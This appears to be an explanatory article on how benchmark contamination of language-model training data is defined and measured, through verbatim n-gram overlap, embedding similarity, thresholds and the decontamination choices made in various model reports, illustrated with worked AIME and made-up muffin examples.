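# Defining Benchmark Contamination by Similarity Thresholds: Verbatim and Semantic Overlap

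## Evaluation sets, training corpora and why overlap matters

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training text contains the questions later used to test it, or text close enough to those questions to count as the same. Developers compare language models by their scores on fixed collections of questions. If a model was trained on those questions, a high score may reflect recall instead of skill. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how similar a training text must be to a test question to count as contamination, and a benchmark that looks clean under one rule can look badly contaminated under another.

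An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, each usually with a reference answer. The training corpus is all the text the model learned from. It includes the web pages, books and code used in pretraining, the worked examples used in fine-tuning, and the problems used in reinforcement learning, a late stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

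### Items and scores

One problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for secondary-school students, is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases greater than 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, includes this problem as an example of its tests. The prompt tells the model to think step by step and finish with a number in a box, and only that number is scored.

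The score is the share of items the model gets right. If a_i is 1 for a correct answer to item i and 0 for a wrong one, the score on N items is (a_1 + … + a_N)/N. Grading the answers can take several steps. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than fifty models on newly held mathematics competitions. Its program converts each boxed answer into a symbolic expression, so that different ways of writing the same number count as equal. A separate language model then checks the verdict, and people review any disagreements. The score is averaged over four attempts at each problem. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

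A benchmark score matters because it is supposed to predict how a model will do on problems nobody has given it yet. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often compute benchmark accuracy when they want generalized accuracy.

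Machine learning has long relied on a method that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls a simple trick. The data is split in two, and builders can do whatever they like with the training part, but their models are ranked on the test part. Because a model has never seen the test part, its success there can stand in for its success on other unseen material. With large language models, nobody really makes this split. One group gathers a corpus from the web, another writes a benchmark, often from the same web, and whether the two overlap depends on luck and later cleaning.

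Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of some kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark's items. It gets that fifth right and half of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. More generally, a model with true ability p that has memorised a share c of the items scores p + c(1 − p). The same memorised share raises a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's, and contamination can change rankings as well as inflate scores.

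Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately pretrained models of several sizes on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and scores on MATH rose with the contamination. Outside such experiments, the evidence is less direct. Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's result on the 2024 AIME, which had long been online, with its result on the 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models of that time did better on the 2024 exam than the human results predicted, often by 10 to 20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. This comparison suggests contamination but does not show the overlapping text, because it does not examine any training corpus.

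### How test items reach the corpus

The most obvious way for benchmark text to enter a training corpus is through the web. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4, a filtered copy of one month's crawl of the web, and described two ways that benchmark text comes to be online. Some benchmarks are made from text that was already on the web, such as the film reviews in the IMDB dataset or the news stories in CNN/DailyMail. Others are uploaded once they are finished, for instance as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Web pages also quote individual benchmark items, especially items from famous exams. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found considerable contamination in only two of the benchmarks it checked, ENEM and BLUEX, which both cover prominent Brazilian entrance exams.

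A test set that is available on the web may still be absent from a training corpus. Dodge and colleagues found many standard language-understanding test sets on GitHub, but when they searched the unfiltered crawl for phrases from them, they found none of the datasets.

Public datasets are a second route, because developers assemble training material from collections that other people have released, and these may include a benchmark's test items. Large parts of a benchmark can end up even in the late, supposedly curated stages of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their corpus. The model's ZebraLogic score, which the Olmo team had reported, rose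 from 28.4% to 32.9% during the stage that contained the copies. The team has since corrected the error. Few developers publish enough for outsiders to find such copies, so the case does not show that Olmo is worse than its rivals.

Training corpora also include synthetic data, which is text that language models write to train other models. Much of it starts from existing problems, some of which are benchmark items. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) audited sixteen open corpora of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, with about 1.67 million entries in total. Developers build such corpora by scraping, generating and recombining problems from many earlier sources. A benchmark item that goes through this process may come out intact, reworded or with new numbers.

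All three routes appear in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), which describes how the team cleaned the corpus for a family of open models. The team removed 88,625 documents that matched benchmark items. About two thirds of them came from four datasets: one of synthetic data-science material, one of public instruction-style data, and two of web text. The removed documents made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any one dataset, but benchmarks are small too, and 1,462 of the removed documents matched MATH-500, which has 500 items. Nearly 85% of all matches were with items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, while AIME 2025 had none.

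The fourth route is coincidence, where two people invent the same problem independently. Balunovic and colleagues tested models within days of each competition, so the models could not have trained on copies of the new exam. They then used an AI search tool to look for earlier versions of the problems, and found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and 1 HMMT 2025 problem online in similar form. A version of the base-b problem above, for example, was on the question-and-answer site Quora. Most of the nine were easy and made little difference to the results. Still, a recent publication date does not guarantee that an item is new.

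Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, also describe leakage after a model's release, when people expose it to benchmark items while using it. Overlap has also become more likely as training corpora have grown. C4 held 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion, about 140 times as many. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that unless filtering improves in proportion, we should expect more test items to end up in the training data.

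### The question alone, or the question with its answer

A corpus may contain the base-b problem without its answer, 70, nearby. Dodge and colleagues introduced the distinction between input contamination and input-and-label contamination, which later work has kept. In input contamination, the corpus contains the question, passage or sentence that the model will receive. In input-and-label contamination, it also contains the answer, and in their view no valid split between training and test then exists.

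They counted a match only when the whole text was identical apart from capitals and punctuation, and the results varied widely. QNLI is a test in which the model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contained 53.6% of QNLI's sentences and 1.8% of its questions. For tasks where the answer is a piece of prose, they searched C4 for the reference answers. They found 15.49% of the reference summaries in XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, and 24.88% of those in TIFU-short, another summarisation set. A model that has seen the target text can learn to reproduce it without learning to summarise.

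Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, explains that exposure to a question with its answer is generally worse than exposure to the question alone, because the model can memorise the link between them directly. Exposure to the question alone can still help, especially in tests that give the model few or no worked examples, where familiarity with the inputs is an advantage. How much it helps depends on the task. A memorised film review does not determine whether a grader labelled it positive, whereas a mathematics question does determine its answer, and a leaked solution saves the model the work of deriving it.

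Any published contamination rate depends on which parts of a test item are matched. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a search that counts an item as contaminated when one document contains all its input fields, whether or not the answer is there, and presents the result as an upper bound on exact-match contamination. An item with a single input, such as a review, can be counted even if the review is in the corpus for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. In the cleaning of *K2-Horizon*, each item has separate parts for the question, the answer and any accompanying passage, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything.

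### The vocabulary of matching

A token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a word or a fragment of one. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or, in some studies, n consecutive words. For example, the phrase "the sum of all integer bases" contains four 3-grams of words: "the sum of", "sum of all", "of all integer" and "all integer bases". A text of L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams. Short n-grams are common, but a long one seldom appears in two places by accident, so a shared long n-gram is evidence of copying. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training models to operate a computer terminal, slides a 13-token window along each training task, one token at a time, and flags the task if any window also occurs in a benchmark task.

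Researchers use embeddings to detect text that expresses the same meaning in different words. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a vector, and cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. For vectors u and v, it is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

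An LLM judge is a language model that reads two texts and decides whether they are the same item. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the training texts nearest to each benchmark item, then gave a sample of the pairs to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, which returned a yes or no, the type of relation and an explanation. They needed the judge because different problems can have similar embeddings.

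### What lies between a copy and a topic

Cheng and colleagues define contamination as the training set and the test set having a member in common, but it is hard to decide what counts as a common member. Everyone calls it contamination if the corpus contains the base-b problem word for word, followed by its answer, 70, but almost nobody does if it contains a textbook chapter on number bases. *DCR* (2025) is an exception. It recognises a "semantic level" of contamination, which it represents with papers on the same task as the benchmark and encyclopedia text introducing that task. Some experimental evidence supports the majority view. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts nearest to the items of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, excluding duplicates, accuracy stayed close to its initial 66%. The same treatment lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic.

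The definitions disagree about texts that fall between these two cases, and the labels that Xin gave to human reviewers describe this range fairly well. A training text may be equivalent to the item, meaning that it poses the same problem, possibly in other words. It may expose the solution without posing the problem, like a forum post remarking that the answer depends on which b make b + 7 a divisor of 56. It may be a changed instance, with the same template and different numbers. For example, if the question is when the numeral 15 divides the numeral 95, the same argument gives bases 15 and 35 and the answer 50. Or it may be a distinct problem that uses a related technique.

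Reasonable people disagree most about the changed instance. Xin considers it a mistake to remove such an instance from a corpus, because it is legitimate practice material that doesn't contain the answer to the benchmark item. Balunovic and colleagues discuss benchmarks that alter the numbers in old problems to avoid contamination, and object that this doesn't avoid it entirely because the altered problems rely on the same patterns of reasoning. Both positions are coherent, since a model trained on the 15-and-95 version has learned something real about divisibility but also gets an easier test than the setters intended.

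Even careful readers sometimes disagree about which label fits. Xin's two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs, each made up of a training problem and a benchmark item. They chose the same label for 89.4% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the other 63. Nobody can read a whole corpus this way, so in practice a computed number has to replace the reader's judgement.

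## The general definition: a similarity function and a threshold

Almost every computable definition of contamination has the same form. Let x be a benchmark item, D the training corpus, and d any piece of text in D. A similarity function s takes x and d and returns a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how alike they are. A threshold τ (tau) is the lowest number that counts as a match. The corpus contaminates the item if

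max over d in D of s(x, d) ≥ τ.

In practice, this means finding the training text most similar to the item and checking whether the similarity reaches the threshold. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) calls the number compared with the threshold a contamination score. It ranges from 0, when the corpus holds no trace of the item, to 1, when the item is maximally contaminated.

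Whoever applies the formula must choose s and τ. Choosing s means deciding how much text makes up one d, which parts of the test item to compare, what to strip from both texts beforehand, and whether matches in different places add up. They must also decide whether a match is a reason to discount the test item or to delete the training text.

### A worked example

A common similarity function is the share of the item's n-grams that also occur in the training text:

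s_n(x, d) = (number of n-grams of x that occur in d) / (L − n + 1).

Here L is the length of the item, so the denominator is the number of n-grams in it. For example, this made-up item has 23 words: "A bakery sells 24 muffins in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many muffins does it sell that day?" The answer is 36. The item has sixteen word-level 8-grams and eleven word-level 13-grams.

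Suppose the corpus contains one of three texts. The first is an exact copy. The second is an altered copy in which the bakery sells 36 muffins in the morning instead of 24. The third is a paraphrase: "Before noon a baker sells two dozen muffins, and after lunch he sells half that number. What is his total for the day?"

| Training text | Its answer | Share of 8-grams | Share of 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
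| Exact copy | 36 | 16/16 = 1 | 11/11 = 1 |
| Altered copy | 54 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 7/11 ≈ 0.64 |
| Paraphrase | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The altered copy shares an unbroken run of 19 words with the item, from the first "muffins" to "day". That run contains 12 of the item's 8-grams and 7 of its 13-grams. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of machine translation, uses a threshold of 0.7 adopted from earlier work. At that threshold, the item is contaminated if n is 8 and clean if n is 13, even though the corpus and the item are the same.

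The new number changes the four n-grams that begin at the first four words, whichever length is used, but four is a larger share of the 13-grams (11) than of the 8-grams (16). The position of a change matters too. If an otherwise exact copy has a misprint in the twelfth word, "many", the 13-gram share drops to 0 because every 13-gram in the item includes that word, while the 8-gram share drops to 0.5. A misprinted copy of the same problem therefore scores lower than the copy with a new number and a different answer.

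The paraphrase shares many single words with the item but never two in a row, so it scores 0 for every n above 1. That score is hard to defend, because a model that solved the paraphrase during training has already solved the test item. Whether the altered copy deserves its high score of 0.75 depends on whether practice on the same template counts as an unfair advantage.

### Moving the threshold and changing the function

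F(τ) is the set of items flagged at threshold τ. An item that reaches a high threshold also reaches every lower one, so F(τ′) is a subset of F(τ) whenever τ′ > τ.

The same holds when training texts are flagged. When Xin applied cosine thresholds to the sixteen mathematics corpora, a threshold of 0.80 removed 16,067 entries. The number fell to 7,701 at 0.85, 2,720 at 0.90, 1,491 at 0.95 and 1,106 at 0.98. No threshold could have brought it below 1,021, because the rule also removed every entry flagged by a separate test of shared wording, and that test alone flagged 1,021.

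How fast the set shrinks as the threshold rises depends on the similarity function, so a threshold of 0.85 means little unless the function is also known. Xin's removals fell by about four fifths when the threshold rose from 0.85 to 0.95. *K2-Horizon* describes a cleaning process that removed documents scoring 0.85 or higher on a measure based on shared n-grams. Raising that threshold to 0.95 would have spared only about an eighth of the 197,149 matches, since about 172,000 of them scored at least 0.95.

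For a given s, changing τ only changes how far down a ranked list items are flagged, whereas changing s can change the ranking. Suppose a corpus contains the altered copy of the muffin item and a full paraphrase of some other item. By 8-gram share, the muffin item ranks first, with 0.75 against 0. A reader who asks only whether the corpus contains the same problem would rank the paraphrased item first. No threshold on the 8-gram share can flag the paraphrased item without also flagging the muffin item. Adjusting τ can restore the old verdicts after a change to s that keeps the order, such as squaring every score, but it can't undo a reordering.

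### Units, fields and normalisation

The unit d may be a sentence, a chunk of fixed size or a whole document. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) works sentence by sentence. A sentence counts as contaminated if it shares any n-gram with the evaluation data, and a document counts as contaminated if any of its sentences does. The muffin item has a 15-word sentence and an 8-word one. If n-grams may not cross the full stop, only three 13-grams remain. All three contain the number of muffins, so the altered copy matches none of them. If n-grams may cross it, the altered copy matches seven. A rule that requires only one shared 13-gram therefore flags the item only if n-grams may cross the full stop.

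Embedding measures are often applied to chunks of text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which documents two Nvidia models, splits both the benchmark question and the training text into 512-byte windows, starting every 256 bytes. Its semantic score is the highest cosine similarity between any window of the question and any window of the training text. Because the windows overlap, at least one contains the whole of any passage up to 256 bytes long. The muffin item is 115 bytes, so it would fit whole in a window, but more than three quarters of that window could be about something else, which would also affect the embedding.

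The same developers combine two similarity functions. A question and a training text go to an LLM judge if their semantic score is at least 0.75 or if the text contains at least half of the question's n-grams. The judge labels the pair and grades its severity, and the text is removed if the label is contaminating and the severity is 3 or more. The procedure therefore has three thresholds, and a text stays in the training data if it falls below both of the first two or below the third.

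An item may have several parts, such as a question, an answer, a list of options, and a passage to read. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search index for very large corpora, compares only the question, because an answer may be a bare number or option that identifies nothing. For reading tasks it compares the passage. Singh and colleagues append the correct option to the question in multiple-choice benchmarks. Adding the answer may barely affect the score, even when the answers differ. If the muffin item ends with "36" and the altered copy with "54", the altered copy's 8-gram share falls only from 0.75 to 12/17, or about 0.71, although the answer is the most important difference between the two texts.

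How a benchmark item's fields are compared matters. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, says that the first version of the developers' cleaning tool failed on SQuAD v2 and DROP, two reading benchmarks. DROP was a problem because its items put a short question about a long passage. The developers then scored the question, answer and passage separately, with default weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For multiple-choice items, they began to match the full text of an answer instead of its letter.

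Developers must also decide which items belong to the benchmark, since many benchmarks have a training split as well as a test split. The Olmo team removed matches with any split, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, because some of its own evaluations use training splits for a larger sample. The K2 team counted only the test split for GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and ARC (science questions). *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, went further and deleted from its search index every 13-gram that a benchmark's test split shared with its training split.

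Normalisation is the processing applied to both texts before they are compared. It usually means converting capitals to lower case and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a copy. The *MixtureVitae* procedure also removes common words such as "the" and "in", to focus on substantive content. With a typical list of such words, this reduces the muffin item from 23 words to 12: "bakery sells 24 muffins morning half many afternoon many muffins sell day". That is too short to contain a word-level 13-gram, so even an exact copy would go unnoticed unless the rule treated short items separately.

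Heavy normalisation can loosen even an exact-match rule. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers look for exact matches between training and benchmark theorems after deleting comments and proofs and anonymising the theorems' names. Theorems that differ only in their names, proofs or comments therefore count as identical. To avoid chance matches between short, generic statements, the developers confirm a match automatically only if the remaining text has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters.

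Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, define "syntactic contamination" as occurring when the training data contains a test item altered by a permitted transformation. These transformations include new punctuation or spacing, synonyms, and rephrasing that keeps the meaning of the words. Their example is a coding question that differs from the test item only in an opening sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. They count such cases as contamination but acknowledge a continuing debate about this, since it is hard to tell a model's recall from its reasoning.

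### One match or several

The maximum in the general formula picks out the single best piece of training text. Many published scores pool matches from the whole corpus instead. *Infini-gram mini* takes 50-character substrings of an item, starting a new one at each word, and computes

η = (number of substrings that occur anywhere in the corpus) / (number of substrings).

The matching substrings may come from many unrelated web pages, so such a score is a function of the item and the entire corpus, s(x, D). An item can reach the threshold even if no single document resembles it much.

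Suppose two 40-word items are scored by the share of their words that lie in a match. The corpus contains one 20-word run from the first item and two separate 12-word runs, on different pages, from the second. Pooling the runs gives the first item 20/40 = 0.5 and the second 24/40 = 0.6. If only the longest run counts, the first item still scores 0.5, but the second falls to 12/40 = 0.3. A threshold of 0.55 on the pooled score therefore flags only the second item, while a threshold of 0.4 on the longest-run score flags only the first.

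Benchmarks built from templates repeat stock phrases, and Singh and colleagues give "is to the left of the red ball" as an example. An item made up of such phrases can look heavily contaminated even if nobody ever copied it. Singh and colleagues proposed the longest-run score with these cases in mind.

They also distinguish between counting n-grams and counting tokens. A shared run of eight tokens contains one 8-gram and a run of nine contains two, so the ninth token doubles a score based on 8-grams but raises a token-based score by only an eighth. In the muffin example, every word in the 19-word run belongs to a shared 13-gram. The altered copy therefore scores 19/23, or about 0.83, by share of words whether n is 8 or 13, so the verdict at the 0.7 threshold no longer depends on n.

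Neither the maximum nor the pooled share depends on how often a match occurs. Singh and colleagues therefore tried requiring an n-gram to appear at least 1, 5, 10, 20 or 100 times in the corpus. With any minimum above 1, an item that appears in full with its answer, but only once, can score 0.

### Flagging items or removing training text

Once a pair matches, evaluators can discount the item and developers can delete the training text. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* considered both options and used the first, dropping 162 examples from the WMT'24 translation test because their source text scored above 0.7.

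*Hubble* (2025) uses both methods. It studies what models memorise by inserting chosen passages into a training corpus a known number of times, so copies already in the corpus would make the count wrong. For longer passages, it deletes the training documents that overlap. When a passage exceeds 40 tokens, it looks for shared runs half as long as the passage. Test items are usually very short, and deleting every document that contained one could remove too much of the corpus, so *Hubble* instead drops the items that already appear there verbatim.

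The two directions produce very different percentages from the same matches. Spiesberger and colleagues found that semantic duplicates were rare in the corpus even though most test items had at least one. *K2-Horizon* reports contamination rates as shares of training documents, which can't be converted into shares of items. For GSM8K, the K2 team recorded 5,218 matches in 966 documents. Each match pairs one document with one item, so the average contaminated document contained more than five items. But the same items may recur in many documents, so the totals don't show how much of the test was exposed.

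The direction of comparison also affects the denominator. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a filter that discards a training document if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occur in the evaluation set. The evaluation texts were documents held out from the Pile, a large text collection, so the two sides were of similar kinds. With short items, the same rule would find almost nothing. A 1,000-word web page that quotes the muffin item in full has 988 13-grams, of which 11 match. The page therefore scores about 1%, even though the item scores 100% when the overlap is measured as a share of the item's own 13-grams.

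One remedy is to divide by the length of the shorter text. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a rule of this kind, which removes a training sequence if its longest common sequence with a test item has a length of at least 13 and is at least 0.6 times as long as the shorter of the two. The fixed minimum guards against chance matches between very short texts, and the 0.6 ratio keeps long texts from being removed over one shared phrase.

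Developers who delete training text must also decide how much to delete. The K2 team removed the whole document rather than just the matching lines. The *daVinci-Prover* developers removed every chunk of any example that contained a matching passage, along with any copies repeated later in training.

### When a whole benchmark counts as contaminated

Reports often call a whole benchmark contaminated, which requires a second threshold. If F is the set of items in benchmark B that meet the definition of contamination, the benchmark counts as contaminated when |F|/|B| ≥ ρ, where ρ (rho) is some minimum share.

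Published definitions imply widely different values of ρ. Chen and colleagues define exact contamination as the existence of any data point that is in both the training data and the test data, so one shared item is enough and ρ is 1/|B|. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines semantic contamination as requiring the contaminating data to include a text with the same meaning as each test item. Read literally, that makes ρ equal to 1, so a corpus with paraphrases of 999 items out of 1,000 would not qualify as contaminated. Cheng and colleagues mention formal definitions that treat full and partial contamination of a dataset as separate cases. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports the percentage of items in which matches cover more than 80% of the tokens, without classifying the benchmark as contaminated or not.

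A mathematical result in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how easily a benchmark can fail the one-item test. Suppose that a benchmark has k items from a pool of M possible problems, and that a training corpus contains N problems, each drawn at random from the same pool. One draw misses the whole benchmark with probability 1 − k/M, so the probability that the corpus contains at least one item is

1 − (1 − k/M)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−kN/M).

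With 1,000 items, a trillion possible problems and a billion training problems, kN/M equals 1, and the benchmark has about a 63% chance of being contaminated under the one-item rule. The expected number of exposed items is about one, which could change the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so the score is still sound. The formula is a poor guide to actual contamination rates, because people copy benchmarks in bulk and real corpora therefore don't draw problems evenly. But it does show that a large enough corpus will contaminate almost any benchmark under a one-item rule.

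Whether a benchmark counts as contaminated depends on both thresholds. *Infini-gram mini* calls an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, 60 have an η of 50%, 5 have an η of 100% and the rest have an η of 0%. If only dirty items count, 5% of the benchmark is contaminated, but if suspicious ones count too, the figure is 65%. With ρ at 10%, the benchmark is therefore classed as contaminated only if suspicious items count.

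### Formal definitions in the literature

Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, sort contamination into four levels. They expect both the harm and the ease of detection to increase from the semantic level to the label level. They describe the levels in words, without a similarity function or a threshold. *DCR*, which has several of the same authors, later gave each level an inequality.

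| Level | Description in the 2024 survey | Condition in the later formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Content on the same topic or from the same source | Semantic similarity of d and b ≥ θ₁ |
| Information | Metadata, label distributions, outside reviews | Similarity of d to information about the benchmark ≥ θ₂ |
| Data | Test inputs without labels | Similarity of d and b as data samples ≥ θ₃ |
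| Label | Test inputs with labels | Similarity as data samples ≥ θ₄, and the same label |

In the table, b is a benchmark item and each θ is a predefined threshold. At any level, one pair that satisfies the inequality is enough to count as contamination. The paper leaves the similarity functions general, and it estimates contamination at each level by asking the model questions rather than by applying the inequalities to a corpus.

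The altered muffin text counts as harmless only at the label level, because its answer is 54 and the benchmark item's is 36. At the data level it would probably count as a match. The semantic level is very broad, with one example pairing a benchmark sentence stating that Donald Trump is the 47th US president with a training sentence stating that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. By that standard, any corpus that includes the news contaminates any test of current affairs. The boundaries between the levels also shift. The formal definition places a benchmark's training split at the information level, but the experiments use training splits to simulate the data level.

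The survey by Xu and colleagues defines contamination in general as exposure to benchmark data that leads to distorted results, so exposure alone is not enough. The Olmo team found all of GSM8K in its training data, yet the model did better on GSM8K when the team trained it on the cleaned data. Having GSM8K in the training data counts as contamination under any definition based on overlap, but it is doubtful whether it does under the survey's definition, because the copies didn't inflate the score.

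Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leak of information that signals the correct label of at least one test example, without reference to similarity. They treat the leaked text as the output of a function applied to the test set. The function may select part of the set or scatter it among other documents. It may also change individual examples by masking some of the content, "noising" it (which includes paraphrasing), or adding material such as wrong answer options.

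Palavalli and colleagues generally don't count test inputs without labels as contamination. They class their use as transductive learning, a long-standing practice of training on unlabelled test data. Under their definition, an exact copy of the muffin question without its answer is therefore not contamination, but the paraphrase followed by "36" is. The 8-gram share is 1 for the exact copy and 0 for the paraphrase. Dodge and colleagues would call the exact copy input contamination. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) had earlier named three kinds of contamination, from exposure to a benchmark's annotation guidelines, to its raw text and to its annotations. Palavalli and colleagues accept only the last. Their definition is hard to apply because no search of a corpus can measure a "signal", so anyone applying it has to fall back on some measure of similarity.

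The definition in *Olmo 3* is closer to the general formula. Contamination is a "sufficient presence" of an evaluation sequence e in a training sequence t, and the threshold determines how much is sufficient. If T is the set of training sequences and E the set of evaluation sequences, the task is to divide all the pairs in T × E into a contaminated set C and a pure set P. Because C consists of pairs, an evaluator can use it to discount every e that appears in it, and a developer can use it to delete every t that does.

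The Olmo team also wants the score to detect whether t derives directly from e, rather than resembling it by chance or being source material for it, such as an encyclopedia article that a quiz question quotes. But derivation depends on a text's history, and a similarity function measures only resemblance. The version of the base-b problem on Quora was online before the 2025 AIME, so it can't derive from the exam, but a model trained on it would have had the same advantage.

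## Measures of verbatim overlap

Most developers decide whether a training text copies a benchmark item by comparing only their wording. They can check trillions of tokens this way because looking up a short run of words in a table takes almost no time, whereas embeddings and LLM judges require running a neural network. The rules differ mainly in how long a shared run must be to count and how much a small edit lowers the score.

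### Any shared run

For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI treated a single shared n-gram as a match. Before training, it searched the corpus for 13-grams that also occurred in a benchmark, ignoring case and punctuation. It removed each match along with a 200-character window around it, discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters, and dropped the whole document if the cuts left more than ten pieces. OpenAI had at first deleted the whole document over one match, but this could remove an entire book because a benchmark used a Wikipedia article that quoted one line of it. Because of a bug, the filter failed on long documents such as books anyway, and OpenAI didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much.

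After training, they used the same idea to flag benchmark items, but chose n separately for each benchmark. They set it to the fifth-percentile item length in words, with a minimum of 8 (except in synthetic tasks such as anagrams) and a maximum of 13. An item was "dirty" if any of its n-grams occurred anywhere in the corpus. When n is 13, a 300-word item that shares 13 consecutive words with a web page is as dirty as one that the page copies in full, but the rule misses a copy with every twelfth word changed.

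GPT-3's developers ignored any 13-gram (a sequence of 13 words) that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or well-known phrases. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the guide to a widely available cleaning program, gives similar defaults, with n-grams of up to 13 words and a limit of 10 matches. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus translated into 36 languages, used this program and removed a document only if the matched n-grams occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. The limit also exempts a famous exam question that a dozen websites quote. Deleting duplicate pages first, as GPT-3's developers did, helps only a little, because pages that quote the same question usually differ in everything else.

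The rule is still in use. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which generates whole textbooks as training data, flags a document for a single shared 13-gram. It describes the resulting counts as upper bounds on test-item leakage, but notes that the check does not rule out paraphrases. *Tmax* found no shared 13-gram between its training tasks and two terminal-use benchmarks.

The amount of text in a 13-gram depends on the unit counted. *Beyond Rephrasing* counts a Chinese character as half a word, so a match in Chinese requires 26 characters. Tokens are a less consistent unit because their length depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Jais 3* (2026), which documents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that its tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, while cl100k, a common alternative, uses 4.17. An eight-token match therefore covers more than four Arabic words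 with the Jais 3 tokenizer but fewer than two with cl100k, which is too short to be evidence of copying.

For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI checked a sample of each benchmark item's text instead of searching exhaustively. It removed spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character substrings from each item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of the three occurred in the training data. Fifty characters without spaces are about ten English words.

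The result then depends partly on chance. Suppose a 200-character item shares only a 60-character quotation with the corpus. Of the item's 151 possible substrings, 11 lie inside the quotation, so three draws include at least one of them about 20% of the time, and two runs of the test can give different results. The rule also treats edits unevenly. In the muffin example, every possible substring contains the twelfth word, so the test always misses a copy with a misprint in that word, but it has only a 1 in 27 chance of missing the copy with a new number and a different answer.

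The strictest rule in recent use counts only complete copies. For problems in ordinary language, *daVinci-Prover* requires the whole problem statement to match after normalisation and to contain at least 12 content tokens. It leaves approximate matches for people to review instead of counting them automatically. Confirmed overlaps, including those in formal proofs, made up at most 0.034% of the corpus's tokens.

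### The share of the item that matches

For PaLM, a 2022 model, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. Under this rule, a single quoted line is no longer enough to mark a long item as contaminated. But changing one word in the middle of an item breaks eight 8-grams, so scattered edits lower the score quickly. If the training data contains only a copy of a 40-word item with the 12th, 22nd and 32nd words changed, the copy keeps 37 of the 40 words but only 9 of the 33 8-grams, or 27%, so the item counts as clean.

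Meta's rule for Llama 2 (2023) tolerates such edits. It scores each item by the percentage of its tokens that lie in a span shared with the training data. The span must be more than ten tokens long, and the two versions may differ in up to four positions. These differences can't be in the span's first ten tokens or at its end, so the position of an edit still matters. If each word counts as one token, the edited 40-word copy is one continuous match and scores close to 100%. Meta called items below 20% clean and items at 80% or more dirty. It also compared model performance on two broader groups, "not clean" (20% or more) and "not dirty" (below 80%), so an item at 50% belongs to both.

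Shorter n-grams make a token-based score less strict about what counts as overlap, even when it allows no mismatches. *Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, measures the share of an item's tokens that fall in matching 5-grams and sets a threshold of 0.3. A 40-token item exceeds that threshold with 13 tokens in matching 5-grams, which three stock phrases could supply.

The longest-match score avoids this problem. Singh and colleagues compared the options on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that the longest match generally gave a better signal than pooling all the matches. But if someone changes one word in the exact middle of an item, the longest match falls to half the item, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference.

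### Edit distance

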